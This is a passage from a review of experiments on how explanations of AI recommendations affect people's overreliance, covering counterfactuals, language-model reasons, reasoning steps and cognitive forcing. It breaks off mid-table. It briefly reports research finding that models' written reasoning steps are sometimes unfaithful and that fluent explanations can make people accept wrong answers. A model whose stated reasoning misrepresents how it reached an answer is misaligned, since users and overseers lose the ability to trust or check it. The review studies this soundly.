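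The therapists and students also seem to have responded differently to counterfactuals. The students rejected 56 percentage points more of the wrong outputs and only 13 points more of the right ones, so they told the two apart better. The therapists rejected 31 points more of the wrong outputs and 29 points more of the right ones. They appear to have become more sceptical of the AI in general, which improved their results only because it was usually wrong. Their net gain was also not statistically significant.

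The AI erred far more often in the experiment than in ordinary testing, where its F1 scores were 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. (An F1 score combines the share of positive identifications that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and 1 is perfect.) If acceptance changed by the same amounts with a more accurate AI, the extra rejections would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time.

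Other figures in the paper cast doubt on how much of the difference came from the counterfactuals. Lee and Chew compared people's first and final answers when the AI was wrong.

| Fall in F1 score after seeing wrong AI output (points out of 100) | Feature explanation | Counterfactual added |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Students | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Both groups did worse with either version than they had alone. Adding counterfactuals reduced the students' loss by only 4 points, yet their final answers on these cases were right 56 percentage points more often. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but a mismatch this large suggests that the students' first answers, given before they saw any AI output, were already much better in the counterfactual condition. If the cases chosen for that condition were easier, this could account for much of the headline result. Counting how often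 people abandoned a right first answer, which is the narrow definition of overreliance, would have helped settle this.

Participants took longer to decide with counterfactuals, averaging 75 seconds compared with 57 without them. The therapists went from 49 seconds to 70, a slightly larger increase than the students'. Participants also rated the version with counterfactuals as less useful, more effortful and more frustrating, and one therapist said it could be "more confusing". Even so, eight participants preferred the version with counterfactuals, eight preferred the one without, and one had no preference.

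Average trust was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without them. Lee and Chew argue that the lower figure was better calibrated because the AI was right in only 37.5% of cases. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and participants may have given lower ratings because they disliked reading the text. If so, counterfactuals would also lower trust when the AI was usually right.

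The counterfactual version contained everything in the other version and more, so its benefit could have come from the additional information or from spending longer on each case. Both versions also required participants to give a first answer before seeing the AI's, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactuals would help people who see the AI's answer immediately. It also can't show whether counterfactuals would reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, because nobody saw a recommendation without one. With 17 participants, a few unusual people could also have changed the results considerably.

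### Four formats for loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared more formats with a larger sample. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, most of whom had little experience with loans, and asked them to accept or reject eight applications with 11 attributes each. There were six groups of about 48 people. One worked without AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information with one of these explanations:

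- the three most similar past applications
- a chart of SHAP values
- a rule, with figures for how reliable it was and how many cases it covered
- three counterfactuals generated with DiCE

Participants practised on eight other applications and learned the right answer after each. In the main test they received no feedback, but earned £0.12 for each correct decision. Participants saw that the AI was right 83% of the time on test data, but it was right on only five of the eight applications in the main test.

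Cau and Spano predicted that feature explanations would make people most accurate, but counterfactuals had a slightly larger estimated effect (0.39 in log-odds, compared with 0.34 for feature explanations). Neither effect met the strict significance threshold they had set for multiple tests. The paper's stated baseline is the group without AI, so these estimates may describe a gain over working alone rather than over seeing the AI's answer without an explanation.

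A later, unplanned analysis separated right recommendations from wrong ones. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals led people to rely more on the AI when it was right, but their coefficients seem to fit a different interpretation better. In the model for accuracy, counterfactuals have a coefficient of 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. If the model uses wrong recommendations as its reference case, as this form usually implies, counterfactuals made people more accurate when the AI was wrong and had almost no effect on accuracy when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

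The reliance result (0.98, p = 0.005) is also an adjustment of this kind. It shows that counterfactuals widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations. The gap could have widened because people accepted more right recommendations or because they accepted fewer wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, accepting a right recommendation means making the right decision, so an increase in these acceptances should have appeared in the accuracy results, but it didn't.

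On this interpretation, counterfactuals reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, which would be a better result than Lee and Chew's. The evidence is still weak, because Cau and Spano ran many unplanned tests and the AI was wrong on only three applications. Something unusual about one of those three could have produced the effect.

Overreliance also remained high. The next table gives the share of people who accepted each recommendation, averaged over the five groups that saw the AI's advice.

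| AI's recommendation | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% and 90% | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong | 73% and 85% | 72% |

On average, people accepted 77% of the wrong recommendations and 69% of the right ones. Their decisions were right 52% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have made them right 62.5% of the time. People accepted high-confidence recommendations much more often and rated those decisions as easier. But high confidence increased acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations, so it would have misled people on some applications.

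To measure cognitive load, Cau and Spano asked people to rate the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7. These ratings capture perceived demand, so a low score could mean that an explanation made the decision easier or that the person didn't think much about it. With counterfactuals, perceived difficulty fell more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Yet people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature explanations. A format can be hard to understand and still make a decision feel easier, for instance if the highlighted changes help someone reach a conclusion.

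Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, made no clear difference. Cau and Spano split participants at the median score, and the two halves were about equally accurate and found the decisions about equally difficult. Both groups said the applicant's details had mattered most, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Their decisions suggest the confidence figure mattered more than they thought. Splitting participants into only two groups discards information about differences within each group and could hide a modest effect.

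Wang and Yin had earlier compared four formats, including counterfactuals, in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021). According to Lee and Chew, this randomised experiment found that the effects of explanations differed greatly with people's knowledge of the task. Cau and Spano describe a 2022 follow-up on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. Among people with some knowledge of the subject, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed met more of these goals than other formats did. The goals overlap with appropriate reliance, but a format could help people understand an AI without helping them reject its errors.

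### Ranges instead of single values

An ordinary counterfactual gives one altered case. An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper limit for each input, and any values within those limits should change the AI's decision. The loan officer might read that the system would have recommended approval if the applicant had owed between £5,000 and £7,500 and earned between £30,000 and £35,000. He learns more about how the system behaves than he would from a single altered case.

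Röber and colleagues compared explanation formats in early 2025 with 236 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw either no explanation, a feature explanation, an ordinary counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. They estimated the prices of Dutch houses in a synthetic dataset with help from an AI whose predictions accounted for 77% of the variation in price on test data. The counterfactuals described a house that the AI would value at €50,000 less. In the interval counterfactuals, the width of each interval was 10% of the input's range.

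The experiment had three parts. Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses after seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation. For 20 more houses, they estimated both the price and the AI's prediction before seeing the answers. Finally, for each of 30 houses, they chose whether to let the AI set the price or do it themselves.

| Explanation | Change in pricing error compared with no explanation | p |
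|---|---|---|
| Feature explanation | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Ordinary counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

The changes are in standard deviations, after a mathematical transformation of the errors. Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior to the other formats, but they report no significant differences between explanation types. The estimates for intervals and ordinary counterfactuals differ by only 0.04, though only one of them is statistically significant. The experiment gives some evidence that intervals are better than no explanation, but almost none that they are better than ordinary counterfactuals.

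No format helped people guess the AI's predictions for new houses, which tests understanding more directly than the pricing task in the first part. People shown intervals may have made smaller pricing errors in that task because they moved their estimates closer to the AI's prediction on the screen, rather than because they understood the AI better.

In the last part, people who had seen intervals let the AI set the price more often than people who had seen no explanation. Röber and colleagues call this "demonstrated trust". Participants chose before seeing a prediction and could not have spotted an error in it, so this doesn't measure overreliance. The AI tended to be more accurate than they were, so letting it decide was usually sensible. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, people in every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanation format made no significant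 difference.

People did not seem to take much longer when they saw intervals. The whole session averaged 1,485 seconds with intervals and 1,416 without explanations, and the differences between the groups were not significant. This total includes many tasks in which people saw no explanation, so it doesn't measure exactly how long they spent reading one.

### What people learn for later decisions

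An explanation may also help people after the AI's recommendation is no longer on screen. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) tested this in four experiments with 720 participants in total. Some used an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and others used one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical cases followed the same logic but used unfamiliar technical terms, so the two tasks differed mainly in how much people already knew.

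Participants studied 16 decisions with explanations, then faced 16 new cases without help from the app. One group read counterfactuals, such as "Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more", and the other read causal explanations with matching content, such as "Zoe was under the limit because she drank little". Each explanation mentioned only one feature.

| Experiment | Participants | App's decisions | What participants did with new cases | Effect of counterfactual wording |
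|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | All right | Predicted the app's decision | None |
| 2 | 173 | All right | Decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical | More accurate decisions |
| 3a | 184 | All wrong | Predicted the app's decision | None |
| 3b | 186 | All wrong | Decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical | None |

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals higher but made no better predictions with them, which is the mismatch Byrne describes. In the second, counterfactuals slightly improved people's own decisions, but they did better on only eight of the 16 cases, while causal explanations did better on six. Counterfactuals helped more when the driver or chemical was safe, and causal explanations helped more when it was not. In both situations, the more useful explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome, so people may pay more attention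 to danger than to counterfactual wording.

The last two experiments are the most relevant to overreliance, although they don't measure it directly, since participants saw no recommendation while deciding. In experiment 3b, people's decisions matched the faulty app's output in 43% of drink-driving cases and 53% of chemical cases. Those who knew something about drinking could tell that the app was wrong and ignored what they had learned from it. Counterfactuals did not make them better at recognizing or ignoring the app's errors.

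Kölmel and colleagues studied whether people learn more when they can control the counterfactuals. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 64 students spent 30 minutes working out how a classifier used five features labelled A to E, which had no real-world meaning. All the students could generate sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group used sliders to choose which features the program was more or less likely to change. For the second group, the system varied these settings at random, and for the third, they stayed fixed.

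The three groups did about equally well on a test of how well they understood the classifier, and they were equally satisfied with the explanations. Students with sliders reported the most mental demand and frustration, and students with fixed settings were the most likely to believe they understood the algorithm. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in understanding. It also did not measure reliance, because nobody made a decision with the AI's help.

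The sliders themselves may have caused some of the frustration. According to the paper, high settings make a feature less likely to change. But the paper also describes the highest setting as giving a weight close to zero, which under the scoring formula lowers the penalty for a change and so makes it more likely. If the students' instructions contained the same contradiction, the results may be weak evidence about control over a well-designed tool.

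### Explanations that address a likely mistake

The counterfactuals in these experiments start from the AI's decision and ignore what the user was thinking, whereas a contrastive explanation can start from the user's probable answer. If a loan officer seems likely to approve an applicant because of her steady income, the explanation could acknowledge the income and then say why her debts outweigh it. To do this, the system has to predict both the right answer and the mistake the person is likely to make.

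Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive explanations with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. These explanations described how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would likely make, while the ordinary explanations used for comparison only justified the AI's choice. People who had read the contrastive explanations made better decisions on their own than those who had read the ordinary ones, and were no less accurate while using the AI.

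This may be because an ordinary explanation leaves people to find the flaw in their own reasoning. The officer may read that high debts led to the refusal, agree that debts matter and still give too much weight to income in the next case. An explanation that identifies this mistake shows him what to correct.

Better unaided skill could reduce overreliance later, since someone who knows the task well can check a recommendation with less effort. But the same explanation could affect skill and overreliance differently. When the AI is wrong and the user is right, a contrastive explanation presents the user's sound reasoning as a misconception. A counter-explanation, which gives reasons against the AI's answer, could instead lead people to reject a correct recommendation. To measure how often contrastive explanations mislead people, an experiment would have to include wrong recommendations and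 count how many right answers people abandoned.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on counterfactuals varied so many things at once that a disagreement between two of them says little about the format itself.

| Study | Participants | Task | AI accuracy in the experiment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chew, 2023 | 17 | Stroke patients' movements | 37.5% | Reliance, trust, time, perceived effort |
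| Celar and Byrne, 2023 | 720 | Alcohol limits and chemical safety | 100% or 0% | Understanding, own decisions, helpfulness |
| Cau and Spano, 2025 | 288 | Loan applications | 62.5% | Reliance, accuracy, perceived difficulty |
| Röber and colleagues, 2026 | 236 | House prices | Explained 77% of variation in test data | Accuracy, understanding, willingness to delegate |
| Kölmel and colleagues, 2026 | 64 | Abstract data | Not reported | Understanding, satisfaction, workload |

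Knowledge of the task probably matters most. The loan officer needs experience with borrowers to judge whether £1,500 of debt should decide the case. Participants in Cau and Spano's experiment were barely better than chance, so they had little knowledge to check the counterfactuals against. Celar and Byrne's participants rejected a faulty app's logic more often when they knew the subject. Wrong outputs reduced accuracy less among Lee and Chew's therapists than among their students, although adding counterfactuals seemed to change the students' answers more, possibly because the therapists had less room to improve.

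The experiments also differed in how much each counterfactual changed. Celar and Byrne's explanations changed one feature, while Cau and Spano showed three altered applications at once, each of which could differ from the original in several ways. One of Cau and Spano's participants mentioned the "many changes" but still found them useful for seeing which attributes mattered. More alternatives may give a fuller picture but require more reading. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactuals improved understanding of loan decisions more than a single one. None of the experiments in the table varied only the number of changed features.

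Presentation could explain some of the difference in effort. Lee and Chew put feature explanations in a chart and counterfactuals in sentences, and a therapist who preferred the chart said it was faster to read. The low ratings for counterfactuals may therefore partly reflect the use of text, much as highlighted paths worked better than written directions in the mazes. Cau and Spano used a table that highlighted the altered values. Röber and colleagues addressed this more directly by randomly assigning people to sentences, tables or pictures. Their result for intervals stayed about the same after they adjusted for presentation format.

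An AI's accuracy affects whether making people doubt it more looks like an improvement. Lee and Chew's AI was wrong in most cases, which favoured any format that made people suspicious. Celar and Byrne's app was either always right or always wrong, so their participants never had to tell good decisions from bad ones within a session. A more informative experiment would show the same counterfactuals to people whose AI was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, include a group that saw recommendations without explanations, and report separately how often people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

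## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A program derives a feature explanation or a counterfactual from the AI's inputs and outputs, but a language model can write fluent reasons for any answer. It could use only true statements to justify either approving or refusing the loan applicant, so the loan officer could not tell from the writing which recommendation was right.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as the supporting detail for an answer, whether or not it reflects the process inside the model. The reasoning steps that many newer models write out before they answer may not reflect that process either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents rare cases, on ordinary questions, in which the steps were misleading about how the model got its answer.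 It concludes that reasoning steps are more useful for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

Flagging also introduces errors. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on valid solutions to school mathematics problems included invalid steps with 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written reasons with other kinds of support in three experiments. They later revised the paper as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, so the LSAT results that seemed to favour the verifiability account come from the same research. Participants were university students with a background in science or technology and earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

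In the first experiment, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of patterns with one missing and eight options for filling the gap. The students answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. In one half of the session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer and explained it in writing. In the other half, a specialised network gave the answer, and the explanation was a heatmap of the image regions that had most influenced that answer.

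| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. These figures combine written reasons and heatmaps, so they aren't evidence that fluent writing in particular raised confidence. The students also overestimated Claude's ability, because Cohen and colleagues told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, a rough average of the network's 87.9% and Claude's 62.5%.

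A later analysis covered 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. Students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had given their first answer the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9% of the time when they had given it the highest.

In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% for those who saw only the AI's recommendation. Accuracy was 55.0% when a heatmap was added to the recommendation, 57.0% with written reasons and 60.5% with a list of the AI's probabilities for all eight options. None of these additions improved accuracy significantly over the recommendation alone.

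Students who read written reasons and students who saw probabilities differed more in how often they corrected the AI's wrong answers than in how often they accepted its right ones. Those who read reasons accepted 84.2% of the right answers and corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones, while those who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. Correcting an error means choosing the right option, so the uncorrected cases include some in which a student rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong one.

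Each group had 20 people who each saw four AI errors, so the two correction rates represent 13 and 30 cases out of 80, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The groups also saw answers from different AI systems, Claude for those with written reasons and the specialised network for those with heatmaps and probabilities. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on six, and the network's mistakes may have been easier to notice than Claude's. Claude also miscounted the shapes in some puzzles, so the experimenters had to give it the numbers.

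The third experiment used ten LSAT questions with 80 students, again in groups of 20 and with the AI right on six. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, written reasons and probabilities.

| Format | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
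| Reasons by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's reasons did best on every measure, although participants still answered wrongly in more than half of the cases where the model was wrong. Its probabilities were of little use because it often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The model also just wrote down these probabilities when asked how confident it was, whereas the puzzle network's came from its calculations.

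The main claim in the first version of the paper, called the "persuasion paradox", was that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without consistently making them more accurate. The LSAT results don't fit this claim. The revision no longer presents it as a general rule and concludes that no kind of support was best throughout.

The first version also reported a highly significant difference between formats in the puzzles, but the test counted a decision rule as an extra group. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the AI's top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule's accuracy was 69.5%, the highest in the experiment. Because the rule reused the answers of the 20 students who saw probabilities, the revision treats it only as a benchmark.

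In these two experiments, ratings were a fairly good guide to performance, contrary to another claim in the first version. Students rated probabilities clearer than written reasons for the puzzles (4.42 against 3.50 out of 5) and less clear for the LSAT questions (3.74 against 4.40). Both times, the format with the higher rating also produced the higher accuracy.

### Checking facts with reasons on one side or both

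Fact-checking is a harder test of written explanations, because people can read the evidence instead. Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023) asked 80 online participants to judge whether each of 20 claims was true. The claims were written to fool people, and half were true. The AI, an early ChatGPT model called GPT-3.5, worked from ten Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. Each row of the table covers 16 participants.

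| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's verdict and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| The AI's verdict and reasons, with passages | 87% | 43% |
| Reasons for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

People who read one-sided explanations of true-or-false claims accepted 65% of the AI's wrong verdicts. They were less accurate on those claims than people who saw no evidence. Overall, they were about as accurate as people who read the passages (74% and 73%) and much faster, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But they spent about the same time whether the AI was right or wrong, which suggests that they rarely looked harder when it made an error.

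Giving reasons on both sides removed much of the harm when the AI was wrong, but also most of the benefit when it was right. Given the rates in the table and the AI's actual accuracy, people would be right about 69% of the time with two-sided reasons and 76% with one-sided ones. The two formats would do equally well if the AI were right 60% of the time. The two-sided version also left out the AI's verdict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opposing argument.

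Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided. Among those who rejected a wrong verdict after reading one-sided reasons, 40.7% had noticed that the AI contradicted itself. In one case, it called a claim false and then gave facts that supported the claim. With two-sided reasons, people mostly went by which side was more convincing (41.8%) or noticed that both sides had reached the same conclusion (26.9%).

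Convincing reasons could still be false. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument for the claim repeated that ranking, and the argument against it gave the correct one, fifth. A reader who didn't follow baseball had no way to choose between them. Self-contradiction may also have become a less useful clue since 2023, if newer models contradict themselves less often.

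### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately in August 2024. Their 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which answered four of them correctly. The researchers wrote Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. An explanation was a paragraph of up to 180 words, and the sources were three links to relevant pages, most of them accurate.

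| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the experimenters had picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between formats are therefore more informative than the acceptance rates themselves. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points.

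Accuracy was 4.8 points higher with explanations than with sources when the AI was right, but 14.6 points lower when it was wrong. At these rates, sources give higher overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference.

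### Length and expressed confidence

A longer explanation could give people more to check, or it could just look more impressive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. The questions covered school and professional subjects or trivia, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

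In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would have the higher estimate about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the models' own internal probabilities, the figure was 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

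The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and the certainty it expressed. Long explanations had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." As the persuasion account predicts, the long explanations raised trust without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%, compared with 57% for the shortest).

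People responded to the wording about certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged the answers' reliability better. This result is a simulation from existing responses, since nobody used a system that matched its wording throughout. The wording also did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

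### Showing the model's reasoning steps

Unlike explanations written after the answer, reasoning steps can include false starts, doubts and corrections, which might help a reader notice that the answer is unreliable. Many companies show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, so experiments need to test both.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. Participants judged answers by the AI model DeepSeek R1 to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right. The researchers chose these problems because few people at that level could solve them unaided. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

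| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning steps | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the steps | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only reasons for and against an answer improve judgement. Their results for reasoning steps are better than this conclusion implies. The full steps raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The summary and the two-sided reasons each slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. "False trust",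 which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest among those who saw two-sided reasons (40.9%).

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points between two formats could easily be due to chance. The better-supported finding is that none of the formats helped much. The best groups were right on about six judgements in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing.

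Participants seem to have used the quality of the steps to judge whether the answer was right. When they found the full steps helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgements. When they found the steps unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right in 66.7% of their judgements. Confusing steps more often accompanied wrong answers, so some of this distrust was sensible.

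In a larger experiment, reasoning steps made people use less of what they knew. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict which candidates a company had hired. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both saw scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit. This score mattered more than either of the others, and participants knew that the AI didn't have it. They always made their own decision first.

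| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, extra information | Accuracy gained from extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The loan officer would face the same problem if he knew something about the applicant's employer that was missing from her file. Sound step-by-step reasoning about her debts and income might make him less willing to act on what he knew. Three lines of reasoning instead of one made no clear difference to agreement, so in this task the presence of reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length.

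The effect is modest, and part of it may come from a difference in starting accuracy. With the same information, people who saw the reasoning were slightly more accurate because they followed an AI that was better than they were, so they had less to gain from the extra score. Chen and colleagues also report agreement with correct and incorrect recommendations combined, which doesn't show how much of the increase was overreliance.

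Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) tested whether people notice faults in the steps of an AI's reasoning. They planted errors in reasoning about moral situations, each described by a picture and a short text. They then gave 800 online workers one example each and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
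| A missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People can check a contradiction against the previous sentence and an invented detail against the picture, but a missing fact leaves nothing on the screen to check. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning that models produced unprompted. Confident wording made errors harder to spot, with an estimated effect that would reduce a detection rate of 50% to about 38%, but people's trust ratings did not change. Detection is probably lower in everyday use, where nobody asks readers to look for a mistake.

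Finding errors in long reasoning is also hard work. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), nine experienced users tried to locate and diagnose the errors in an example. They found such long texts overwhelming and hard to follow, even though eight of them said they sometimes or often read a model's reasoning steps.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in an explanation's steps to the same facts in the question. People with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25% less than people with plain steps. They judged 84.5% of right answers correctly, compared with 78.8% for people with plain steps, but only 54.8% of wrong answers, which was worse than with plain steps. The highlights saved effort partly by making people more willing to believe the answer.

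*Graphionale* (2026) turned written reasons into interactive diagrams of the argument and tested them with 204 people. For verbal problems, the diagrams brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability than text did, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying. For visual problems, people found the diagrams more engaging and helpful than text, but their trust matched the AI's reliability less well.

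### Does being able to check the answer explain the results?

The verifiability account fits the LSAT results, because readers could see the whole argument. It also fits the tasks in which Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy, since a student's details can't confirm whether that student passed a course. In their experiment, 30.0% of people who saw only a prediction outperformed the AI, compared with 22.5% of those who read the mildly persuasive explanations and 23.8% of those who read the extremely persuasive ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

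The task alone can't explain the results, because the language model's reasons did much better than the expert reasons on the same LSAT questions. The expert reasons came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, where they also failed to improve overall accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had asked the model for one or two sentences about each of the four options, so a student could compare its comment on the chosen answer with its comments on the others. This comparison may have helped as much as the fluency of the writing or the nature of the task.

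The visual puzzles are also checkable in principle. If the AI says that a shape makes a quarter turn from one square to the next, a student can check by looking along the row. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words into a picture takes extra mental effort, which would make the explanation harder to check. The written directions in the maze experiments seem to have failed for a similar reason. But in *Graphionale*, diagrams helped with verbal problems and did harm with visual ones, so words don't always suit verbal tasks, nor pictures visual ones.

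Adding evidence to the same explanation is a more direct test. In the fact-checking experiment, adding Wikipedia passages to one-sided reasons raised people's accuracy on claims the AI got wrong from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not significant with 16 people per group. The passages also increased the time per claim from 1.0 to 2.7 minutes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

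These gains are small partly because many people never used the evidence. Of the 308 participants in that experiment, 189 did not click on any source. When people did click, they spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. When the AI was wrong, they answered 37.0% of questions correctly if they clicked on a source and 24.2% if they didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

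## Experiments with formats that make the user think first or weigh both sides

Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on the sources that could have exposed the AI's errors. Designers have therefore tried to prompt the thinking that people skip, for instance by holding back the recommendation, leaving part of the reasoning unfinished or arguing against the AI's answer. Any of these could reduce overreliance simply by making people suspicious. A format that improves judgement has to widen the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice:

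*gap = share of right recommendations accepted − share of wrong recommendations accepted*

The gap is the percentage of right advice a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong advice they accept. It is about 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss, and 100 percentage points for someone with perfect judgement. Ordinary explanations often barely increase it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the gap grew by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.387).

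### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

In their 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing, Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each list had about ten options, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

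A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next highest amount, which was small. The experiment compared six designs.

| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion at once, the ingredients it had recognised, and four replacements with their estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour |
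| Explanation with confidence | The same, plus a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain |
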